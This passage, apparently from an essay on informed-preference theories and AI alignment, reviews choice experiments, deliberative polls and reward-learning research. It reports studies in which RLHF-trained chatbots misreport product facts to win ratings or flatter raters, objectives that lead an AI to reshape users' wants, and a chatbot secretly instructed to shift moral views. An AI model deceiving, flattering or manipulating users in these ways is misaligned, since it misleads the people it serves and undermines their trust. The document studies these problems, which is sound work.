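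Rosati's objection about authority, Paul's examples and Egbert are mainly reasons to idealize less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to accounts that require only what a person is capable of knowing, and Murphy also thinks a more modest requirement might avoid them. The violinist could talk to older musicians, look after a friend's baby for a week and read about how parents' lives change, and still be recognizably herself. Somebody would have to decide when she had learned enough, and Joe Carlsmith argues that people have to make that choice for themselves.

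## Giving people the missing information, in experiments and in training

Nobody can show the violinist every life she might lead, but researchers can give people one missing piece of information and see whether it changes their minds. People can change what they believe, how they pursue what they want, or what they want for its own sake. Only the last kind of change would favor full-information accounts over simpler theories.

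### Choices that break a person's own rules

Sometimes the missing information is about a person's own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people revise their choices on finding that they have broken a rule they want to follow. The 110 participants, mostly students, went through three stages:

1. They looked at 18 rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Six were standard rules of rational choice, six were the opposites of these, and six were meaningless.
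2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked lotteries that often lead people to break the standard rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was.

The researchers then paid each person according to one decision picked at random, so careless answers could cost money.

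One standard rule is that removing an option you rejected shouldn't change your pick. Suppose someone is offered a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6, or a 20% chance of $7, and picks the $10 lottery. When the $7 lottery is removed, the same person picks the $6 one. The $7 lottery is worse than the $10 one, and may have made it look more attractive. Someone who sees the two choices side by side may decide that one of them was a mistake.

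More than 80% of participants selected each standard rule, and no more than 15% selected any of the opposites. But wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a standard rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants faced 468 conflicts with the standard rules and dealt with them as follows:

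| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't change your pick when a rejected option disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two lotteries share an outcome, don't change your pick when that outcome changes in both | 55% | 0% | 41% |
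| If you pick A over B, don't change your pick when both are mixed with the same third lottery | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts people left unresolved. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to resolve, people left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

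The participants had learned how their choices fitted together, but nothing new about the lotteries, since the odds and prizes had been on the screen from the start. They presumably wanted money as much as before, so most revisions changed only the means of getting it. The rules they selected were a kind of meta-preference, because they concerned how the participants wanted to choose.

Some people will also revise a choice to fit almost any rule. One of the opposite rules tells someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick C over A. When participants had selected an opposite rule and then broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. An online version with 500 people tested only the rule about mixing in a third lottery and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit each of these rules 31% of the time. Because the rates were the same, the online revisions are little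 evidence that people had recognized a mistake.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) reanalyzed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six: the rule about rejected options and the rule about A, B and C. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognize a violation even when somebody points it out. If so, some participants received the missing information without taking it in. Brandt and Railton required information to be vivid as well as complete because this can happen.

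### An argument for each side

Experts have disagreed about one of these rules since 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais put a problem of the following kind to the statistician Leonard Savage. Each lottery has 100 tickets, and you draw one:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
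| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people pick A over B and D over C. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under Savage's theory people should ignore them. Without them, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who picks A over B should also pick C over D. Savage himself first picked A and D, but after thinking it over he switched from D to C and wrote, "I have corrected an error."

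Allais considered A and D a reasonable pair of choices. Lottery A guarantees a million dollars, and a person may value the guarantee. Someone choosing between C and D will probably win nothing either way, and might as well try for the larger prize.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which argument people accept. They gave 29 people a version of the problem, then showed each person the argument against their choices. People who had followed Savage's rule read Allais's argument, and people who had broken it read Savage's. Everyone then chose again. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that few people changed their choices and that most of the group ended with the pair that Allais defended.

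Slovic and Tversky's choices were hypothetical, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, report that later experiments with real money and more people supported the result. In one of these, 60 of 147 people broke Savage's rule at first, and 32 of the 60 followed it after reading the argument for it. But 31 of the 87 who had followed the rule switched to Allais's pair after reading the argument for that pair. The share of people who broke the rule was about 41% both before and after the reading.

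So many people's choices after reflection depended on which argument they had read. Velleman worried about the same kind of dependence on presentation, and here a paragraph of text was enough to cause it. Giving everyone both arguments would be fairer, but their choices might still depend on how the arguments were written.

It is also unclear what kind of change the arguments caused, because the switch from D to C looks the same in two different cases. If someone cares only about money, Savage's argument exposes an error about means. If they also care about having a guarantee, Allais's argument reminds them of an end that Savage's leaves out.

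### Deliberate exceptions

Herweg and colleagues thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had made the standard rules look too good. The absurd opposites may have flattered them by comparison, and nothing on the screen suggested why anyone would want to break them. Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the absurd rules and showed what both lotteries would pay for each number that might come up. In one choice, the payments were:

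| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%, so the last rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's list favors lottery 1. But someone who picks lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly accept slightly worse odds to avoid it.

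The 237 participants could revise all of their choices, including those that broke no rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either description, 70% were intentional. The exception was the rule that favors lottery 1, where mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

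The two experiments disagree partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked for revisions only from people who had selected a rule, which leaves out anyone who disliked it from the start. Herweg and colleagues include those people, but they also include people who skipped a rule because it was confusing, and they count those people's violations as intentional if they changed nothing. The share of violations people would defend is therefore probably lower than Herweg and colleagues' 70%, and the share they would regret is probably lower than Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47%.

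A program that automatically corrected every choice that broke a rule would override some people who had a reason for breaking it. Showing people the conflict, as both experiments did, takes little effort and leaves the decision to them.

### Deliberative polls

Choices between small lotteries don't involve people's larger goals, but deliberative polls deal with political questions, where people might change their minds about what matters. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, have them discuss the issues in small groups, and then survey them again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes a weekend in Philadelphia at which 175 registered voters gave their views on 65 policy proposals before and after discussing them.

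Opinions can also change because of the news, so researchers often ask the same questions of a control group that doesn't take part in the discussions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had such a group. In that study, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms in October 2025.

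Another poll in the same series as the Pennsylvania one, on democratic reform, produced some large changes. Support for one proposal among Republicans rose from 35% to 57% over the weekend. Three months later it had fallen to 48%, still 13 points higher than at the start. The control group did not change in the same way.

It isn't obvious which of these figures is closest to the participants' informed view. At the end of the weekend they had the facts and arguments fresh in their minds, but they had just spent two days in unusual company. Three months later they had had time to reflect, but also to forget. A full-information account would presumably favor the 57%, since forgetting leaves people less informed. But someone who became less supportive of the proposal after explaining it to friends at home may have learned something from those conversations.

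The figures also don't show what changed people's minds. People mostly support a policy because of what they expect it to do, so new beliefs about its effects could explain the whole increase. Or some participants may have met someone the proposal would help and come to care more about people in that position, which would be a change in their ends. Researchers could tell these apart by asking participants, both before and after, what they expect the proposal to do and how much they care about each effect.

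The totals also don't show how many individuals changed their minds. Support would rise by 22 percentage points if 22% of the group came to support the proposal and nobody turned against it, or if 40% came to support it and 18% turned against it. A program meant to predict what one particular person would think after a weekend of discussion would need the individual answers.

### Feedback after the outcome

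Developers can also use people's informed reactions to train a program. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the conversation as soon as it ends. The rating depends on how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose waiting until the outcome is known. Because it would be slow, and sometimes harmful, to let people live with bad advice, they simulate the outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

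1. A user asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy, if any.
3. A language model that serves as a *world model* simulates what happens next. For example, the television arrives and lacks a feature the user needed.
4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

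Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two definitions. Both start from the user's utility, which is the sum of the rewards the user gets after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less. The user doesn't know which state the world is in, for example whether the television has the feature, so each definition averages over the possible states:

foresight value = sum over states of (the user's probability for the state × expected utility in that state)

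hindsight value = sum over states of (the world model's probability for the state × expected utility in that state)

The two formulas use the same user preferences and the same user behavior after the conversation, and differ only in the probabilities. Suppose a television with the feature is worth 1 to a shopper and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot has made the shopper 90% sure that a television has the feature, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the world model gives only a 10% chance, the hindsight value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Ordinary RLHF would reward the chatbot for the 0.8, although the shopper would have done better to buy nothing.

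This applies belief correction to training data. The world model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. The developers don't give it the conversation, so the chatbot can't make an outcome look better by describing it more warmly. But the chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the world model overrates.

### The shopping experiment

In each simulated shopping trip, the chatbot saw a table with the prices and eight features of three products. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask. Each user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and some also wanted a low price. Sometimes the table didn't specify a feature, and an honest chatbot would have said it didn't know.

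Liang and colleagues scored each trip by its true utility:

- 0 if the user bought nothing
- −1 if the user bought a product that didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that met the requirement, divided by the price the user paid

For example, a user who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

The training used no human feedback. A large language model simulated the users and outcomes and judged the conversations, providing 10,000 comparisons for training. Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so users would have been better off buying nothing. When the chatbot was trained with hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. In one case, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF claimed that two did, while the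 one trained with hindsight said that none did. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

These results bear on the dispute over whether RLHF teaches chatbots to mislead people. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected version of the reading experiment, a model that could find the right answers won approval by giving them. The shopping chatbot also had the facts but learned to misreport them, probably because a correct answer to a reading question pleases a judge, whereas "none of these televisions has what you need" disappoints a shopper. But a language model played the shopper during training, and real shoppers may be more suspicious.

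Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep it or return it. Everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
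| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. Participants were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. High first ratings tended to go with good purchases for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but for the other chatbot there was no significant connection between first ratings and how good the purchase was.

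Hindsight training also apparently made the model more accurate in general, although it had practiced only on products. On a set of general tests for made-up information, the hindsight-trained model scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the model before any of this training and 0.43 after ordinary RLHF.

### What the simulation left fixed

The experiment can't show whether information changes people's goals, because the experimenters assigned them. A participant who had to find an 8K television couldn't discover that the resolution didn't matter to them. A real buyer might notice that the picture looks the same from the sofa and wish they had bought the cheaper set, but the experiment would still have scored that set −1.

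The experimenters also decided how much the different outcomes mattered. Their formula scores an unsuitable purchase at −1, treating it as exactly as bad as an ideal purchase is good. That score is too harsh for someone who can easily return a television and too mild for someone who has spent their savings on it. Learning in hindsight that a television lacks a feature doesn't settle how bad that is.

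People who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable television, that person would not have found out, so the rating wouldn't have reflected it. A developer who trained on such ratings might end up with an overcautious chatbot. The true utility score is only slightly better, because it gives 0 for buying nothing whether or not a suitable television was available.

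Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough when a decision has a long chain of consequences. The television example is also easy for the world model, because a table of features contains the answer. If the violinist asked whether to have a child, the world model would have to simulate years of her life, and an evaluator would have to decide whether to judge those years by what she cares about now or by what she would care about then.

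### Predicting an informed view

During training, the language model that judged the conversations predicted how a shopper would react to the truth. This is about the simplest informed view to predict, because the shopper has a stated requirement and either got what they needed or didn't. The study with people checked these predictions only indirectly. It showed that the chatbot trained on them satisfied informed people better, which is what a developer most needs to know, but not that the model could predict what any particular person would say.

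Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest how hard that would be, even for a program with a lot of information about the person. Suppose a program had a record of which rules each participant had selected and which choices broke them, and always predicted that the person would change the choices to fit the rule. It would have been right in about 47% of the 468 conflicts. If it also had data on the most common reaction to each rule, and always predicted that reaction, it would have been right a little under 60% of the time. To do better, it would need information about how the individual thinks.

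A direct test would give a program people's answers from before they learned something, have it predict their answers afterward, and compare its predictions with their actual answers. Deliberative polls collect suitable data. The program would also have to beat the prediction that nobody changes their mind, which will be accurate whenever most people don't. Predicting the group's total isn't enough to help one person, because a program could correctly forecast 57% support but be wrong about who the supporters would be.

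Such a test can check only predictions about information that somebody has received. If a program accurately predicted what people think after a weekend of discussion, its developers might then use it to predict what people would think after a thousand years of discussion. They could not check that prediction, because nobody has had such a discussion. Coherent extrapolated volition would depend heavily on predictions of this kind.

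### How near this comes to full information

A shopper who knows the price of each television and whether it has the required feature nearly meets Fumagalli's standard for informed preferences. More facts would bring the shopper nearer to full information but would rarely change which television to buy, as long as the requirement stayed the same. For purchases like this, hindsight simulation gives developers a usable substitute for an informed person's judgment.

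The political polls are much further from giving people full information. In a weekend, participants can correct some false beliefs about a proposal, but they can't learn everything about its effects or experience life under it. The organizers also have to decide which facts and arguments to present.

The people who chose between lotteries were in one respect the best informed of all, because they knew every prize and its exact probability. No further fact about the lotteries could have helped them choose. Yet some followed Savage and others followed Allais, and many switched sides after reading a single paragraph.

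## When new information changes what a person wants

The people who switched sides after reading one paragraph may have noticed a mistake in how they were pursuing money, or they may have begun to care about something else. Belief correction can handle only the first case, because it starts from a person's wants and assumes they stay the same while the beliefs change.

The person who wants revenge against the Capulets would give it up after a long talk. A program that used belief correction would keep the desire for revenge and correct the person's mistakes about where the Capulets live. The program could instead use what the person would want after the talk, but this would require a reason to favor the later wants. If the program did the talking, it would also have some control over what those wants were.

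Correcting people's beliefs changes some of their preferences in practice. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention their earlier finding that students' educational preferences can depend on inaccurate folk theories and change when those theories are corrected. These may be preferences about means, since a student who drops a study method after hearing that it doesn't work may be just as eager to learn as before. Someone who sees only the change in preference can't tell whether the student's goals changed or only the preferred means.

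### A reward function that the AI can change

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an AI acts, the situation changes, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this model to people whose wants can change. Their version has five parts:

- *s* is the situation in the outside world.
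- *θ* is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *a* is the AI's action.
- A transition rule gives the chance of each next situation and each next cognitive state, depending on the current ones and on the action.
- R_θ is the reward function that the person has in cognitive state *θ*. There is one for every state.

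Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, while sober, a person can have a view about what a friend should do when the person is drunk, and may disagree with that view once drunk.

The model combines beliefs and preferences in *θ*. Carroll and colleagues don't think a change in belief should generally count as a change in reward, and they similarly doubt that losing the desire for breakfast after eating it should count as one. But current methods of learning rewards don't separate preferences from beliefs or from states like hunger, so the learned reward changes when any of them does. Developers who modeled beliefs separately would still have to choose how to use them. For example, they might score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI couldn't raise its score by deceiving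 anyone.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI decides in each round whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and a round without them turns him back. Ordinary Bob scores a round of videos at −100 and a round without them at 10. Converted Bob scores a round of videos at 100 and a round without them at −100. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

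| Whose scores count | Never show the videos | Always show the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's | 100 | −1,000 |
| Converted Bob's | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those of whichever Bob is present in each round | 100 | 800 |

The last row is satisfaction as Bob feels it. He gets −100 from the first round of videos but enjoys the other nine, so an AI that maximizes this total will convert him. It would do so even with only three rounds, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the 30 he would get without the videos.

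An AI that always follows Bob's initial wants will leave him alone if he starts out as ordinary Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his wants, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy videos and will convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob every few months what he wants might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more videos.

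They define a situation as *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to the reward function of every state the person could reach. A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each circumstance. Bob's situation is normatively ambiguous because "never" is best for ordinary Bob and "always" is best for converted Bob. The ambiguity would remain even if the developers knew both reward functions exactly and could predict how the videos would affect him.

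Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob should be converted because he gets 800 instead of 100 assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs and that points from different times can be added up. One could also score ordinary Bob's objection below −100, on the grounds that it should grow with the length of the conversion. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

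Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is harder for defenders of felt satisfaction. In it, a pill raises every score a person gives in the next round by 20. When no pill is in effect, the person scores being left alone at 5 and being given a pill at 0. When one is in effect, the scores are 25 and 20. The person unambiguously prefers to be left alone in both states. Yet over ten rounds, an AI that maximizes felt satisfaction will give the pill nine times, because the scores then total 185, compared with 50 if it always leaves the person alone.

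### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would side with ordinary Bob. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energized Diana rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

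In Diana's case, many people would side with the person she becomes. Bob and Diana have the same reward functions and transition rule, so any general rule that uses only these must give the same answer for both. If people are right about both cases, the difference must come from something the model leaves out.

The example shows that scores and transition odds are not enough to tell the two cases apart. A richer model might do so by recording, for example, whether Diana hired the trainer herself or whether the videos told Bob anything true. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers will find it hard to include every fact that matters. They also acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a meta-preference, such as Diana's wish to be someone who works out.

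Diana's case isn't entirely clear either. Carroll and colleagues say that nudging her is hard to assess and leaving her alone is roughly acceptable, because a trainer that ignores what a tired person says may be paternalistic.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers could give an AI when a person's wants may change, testing each on Bob, Diana and several other cases. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to, and if he became a poet he would come to dislike the life. In another case, a recommender system's clickbait pleases a user at first and then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

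| Objective | Which wants count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | It converts Bob even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | It keeps a converted Bob converted, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | It makes Derek a poet, and can't aim for better wants than he would have developed alone |
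| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each step, but the AI must not change how they develop | It often does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, with all later steps ignored | It serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody may choose the wrong set, and even the right one can lead the AI to change the person's wants |
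| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have | It often does nothing |

The verdicts are Carroll and colleagues' own, and they invite readers to disagree. Derek's case is the most doubtful, because he wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy. Someone who thinks achievement matters more than contentment could say that the AI had helped him.

Privileged reward is the closest of the eight to a full-information account. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this category, along with methods that correct for a person's biases. They see nothing wrong with privileged reward if the chosen set of wants leads to good behavior, but choosing such a set is difficult in complicated situations.

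Their own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids the choice. The AI may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of wants the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one set of wants without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may encourage either career, and the rule doesn't determine which. For Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

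Another option is to give each self some weight. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post about decisions such as becoming a parent, recommends this to people deciding for themselves. The present self decides on behalf of a collective of past, present and future selves, and may give its own values a bit more weight. An AI using this rule over ten rounds would leave Bob alone only if ordinary Bob's scores got more than about 65% of the weight. Somebody would have to set that weight, and both Bobs would have to score on the same scale.

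Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem. A program that plans only two rounds ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but short plans make clickbait attractive. Long plans can lead the AI to change people. Suppose a person has two possible states and can't return from the second to the first. Carroll and colleagues proved that if the person's average satisfaction after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, an AI that maximizes felt satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

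Some of these objectives resemble those used in existing systems. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF can resemble final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, which creates an incentive for the chatbot to flatter them. These matches are loose, partly because they assume that the system can identify each person's state, while real training data mix the judgments of many people in many states.

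### Why nobody can ask the ideal person

All of this would be unnecessary if developers could find a person's one true reward function and use it throughout. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues argue that there are two ways to look for it and that neither is likely to work.

1. Developers could take people's biased and changeable feedback and work backward to what they truly want. This requires an accurate account of how people err, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't provide.
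2. They could put the person in a state of mind in which the person would report their true wants directly. Philosophers have described what that state would be like. Brandt's version of 1959 requires people to be "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Roderick Firth had gone further in 1952, requiring an ideal observer to know and perceive everything. No real person can get into such a state, so nobody can collect feedback from someone who is in it.

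Developers will therefore keep learning reward functions that differ from one occasion to the next. Some differences may come from errors in the feedback and others from real changes in what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true reward function exists, but their argument doesn't depend on this, because even if one exists, a developer who can't obtain it must still choose among the available ones.

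The argument is strong against a standard of full information but weaker against more modest standards, since developers can ask shoppers for feedback after the shoppers learn what they have bought. In Bob's case, however, people disagree about which of the states he could reach is better informed, and Bob, once converted, will say that his own state is.

If the model included an ideal state anyway, ParetoUD would make the fully informed self one more self whose approval the AI needs. That self could block the AI's actions but couldn't direct them, whereas an ideal advisor is supposed to do more than block.

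### How much conversations change people

Bob changes completely after one round of videos. Real people change less, but they can change quickly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise ratings below five and lower ratings above five. In other conversations, a neutral chatbot avoided moral questions.

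| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for stricter ratings (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for more lenient ratings (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings didn't change significantly after the neutral conversations, and people found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The persuasive chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, so extreme ratings that moved back toward it by chance would look like persuasion, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. The ratings don't show whether people's values changed or only their beliefs about the case. Someone persuaded that the relative had been ill would rate the manager less harshly without caring any less about fairness.

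A chatbot may shift what a person values even without trying to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The rest read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. On a questionnaire about values right afterward, those who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests, relative to their ties with others, than those who had read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

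A temporary change in what a person wants can have permanent effects. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a better-paid job in another city, where their partner doesn't want to live. They accept the job and resign from their old one that afternoon, and their usual priorities return the next day. An objective based on what they wanted when they accepted would count this as a success, but one based on what they want a week later might not.

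### Governing how preferences form

*ParetoUD* and the constrained objective treat the AI's influence mainly as a danger. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems can go wrong both by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by preventing legitimate ones. An AI that always did nothing would avoid the first mistake but would never help anyone reconsider.

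Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD on similar grounds, since doing nothing always passes its test. They propose that developers govern how preferences form instead of satisfying a snapshot of them. The AI would still try to improve the person's well-being, as best it could estimate it, but within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the AI shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
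- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve of what happened when looking back from the end.
- *Bounded influence*: the AI shouldn't change preferences too much or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the AI shouldn't be expected to increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the AI is about what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

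They express most of these as mathematical limits. For bounded influence, the limit on the total is:

sum over all steps of (distance between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under a baseline) ≤ influence budget

A second limit applies to each step separately. The baseline could be what would happen with little intervention or, for an educational program, with a human tutor.

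Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately from preferences, which helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Under reflective endorsement alone, converting Bob would be acceptable because he is happy with the result afterward. But if the videos make false claims that he comes to believe, they violate the epistemic integrity constraint, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any false beliefs. The constraint would not rule out videos that changed Bob through a misleading selection of true facts. It also would not rule out a purely moral change, because it applies only to factual errors.

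Kanwal and Tran call the five constraints meta-preferences, although designers would set many of the details and the person might never have thought about them. These details include the influence budget, the baseline, and how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are partly normative and that other constraints might be just as reasonable. They also accept that a baseline of not intervening is unsuitable for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change course.

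Other proposals put conditions on the person's situation instead of on the size of the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference an AI has induced from the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment that the person endorses and can revise. Its conditions include having real options, understanding the consequences, and being able to refuse or leave. Converted Bob would not meet them if the AI had hidden everything else from him, however satisfied he was.

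The philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, argues that a personalized AI advisor should reason through decisions with its user and press them to confront gaps between the values they state, the values they aspire to and what they do. It might remind Diana that she planned three workouts this week and hasn't done any, then ask what she wants to do about it. This is more respectful than nudging her until she gets up, though she will still be tired when she answers.

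## Whether data can settle which correction is right

An AI advisor that presses Diana about her missed workouts follows a rule about which of her wishes count. Its designers have decided that her plan for the week deserves more attention than her wish to stay on the couch. It would be convenient if a program could learn that rule from data about Diana. The argument that data alone can't supply it has three premises:

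1. Data about people record what they choose and say, or what they would choose and say in other circumstances.
2. Many ways of correcting a person's wants fit the same data but lead to different results.
3. People also have preferences about how their wants should be corrected, but data on these meta-preferences leave the same gap.

A program can therefore act on corrected wants only if somebody has chosen a standard for correcting them. More kinds of data wouldn't help, because even a complete library of moral philosophy only records what philosophers have said.

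The argument goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behavior alone doesn't reveal what a person wants. Even if a brain scanner gave the program a perfect list of Diana's present wants, the program would still need a way to distinguish changes that would correct the list from changes that would damage it.

### Insight or mind-hacking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose Nora gives a fifth of her income to charity, and a program can predict with certainty that if she read the novel, she would stop giving and be glad she had read it. Nora would call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Even perfect predictions of both reactions give the program no reason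 to trust one over the other.

Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. But travel, good food and love produce the same kind of signals. Someone who left the machine wanting only to go back might have become addicted, or might have discovered how good pleasure is.

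One possible test is whether the process would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could have convinced Nora of anything, his convincing her of egoism doesn't count in favor of egoism. Carlsmith finds two problems with this test. Attachment to a hometown would fail it, since people grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, but we don't usually call that brainwashing. Also, some manipulative messages would pass because they work only by virtue of their particular content.

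If the orator had convinced Nora that two plus two is five, we could do the sum to show that he had misled her. The theories that Enoch challenged hold that her corrected wants make things good for her. If they are right, there is no similar check on her wants.

### Where a rule for correction could come from

Carlsmith finds drawbacks to a rule for correcting people's wants whether it ignores their attitudes, follows their current attitudes, or follows the attitudes they would have after being corrected.

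Full information is the most attractive rule that ignores people's attitudes. It works well for mistakes about means, such as reaching for the bleach. Facts are less help in Carlsmith's example of Giovanni, who has three inconsistent beliefs. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases are morally the same. He has to give up at least one of these, but he may already know everything relevant about suits and charities.

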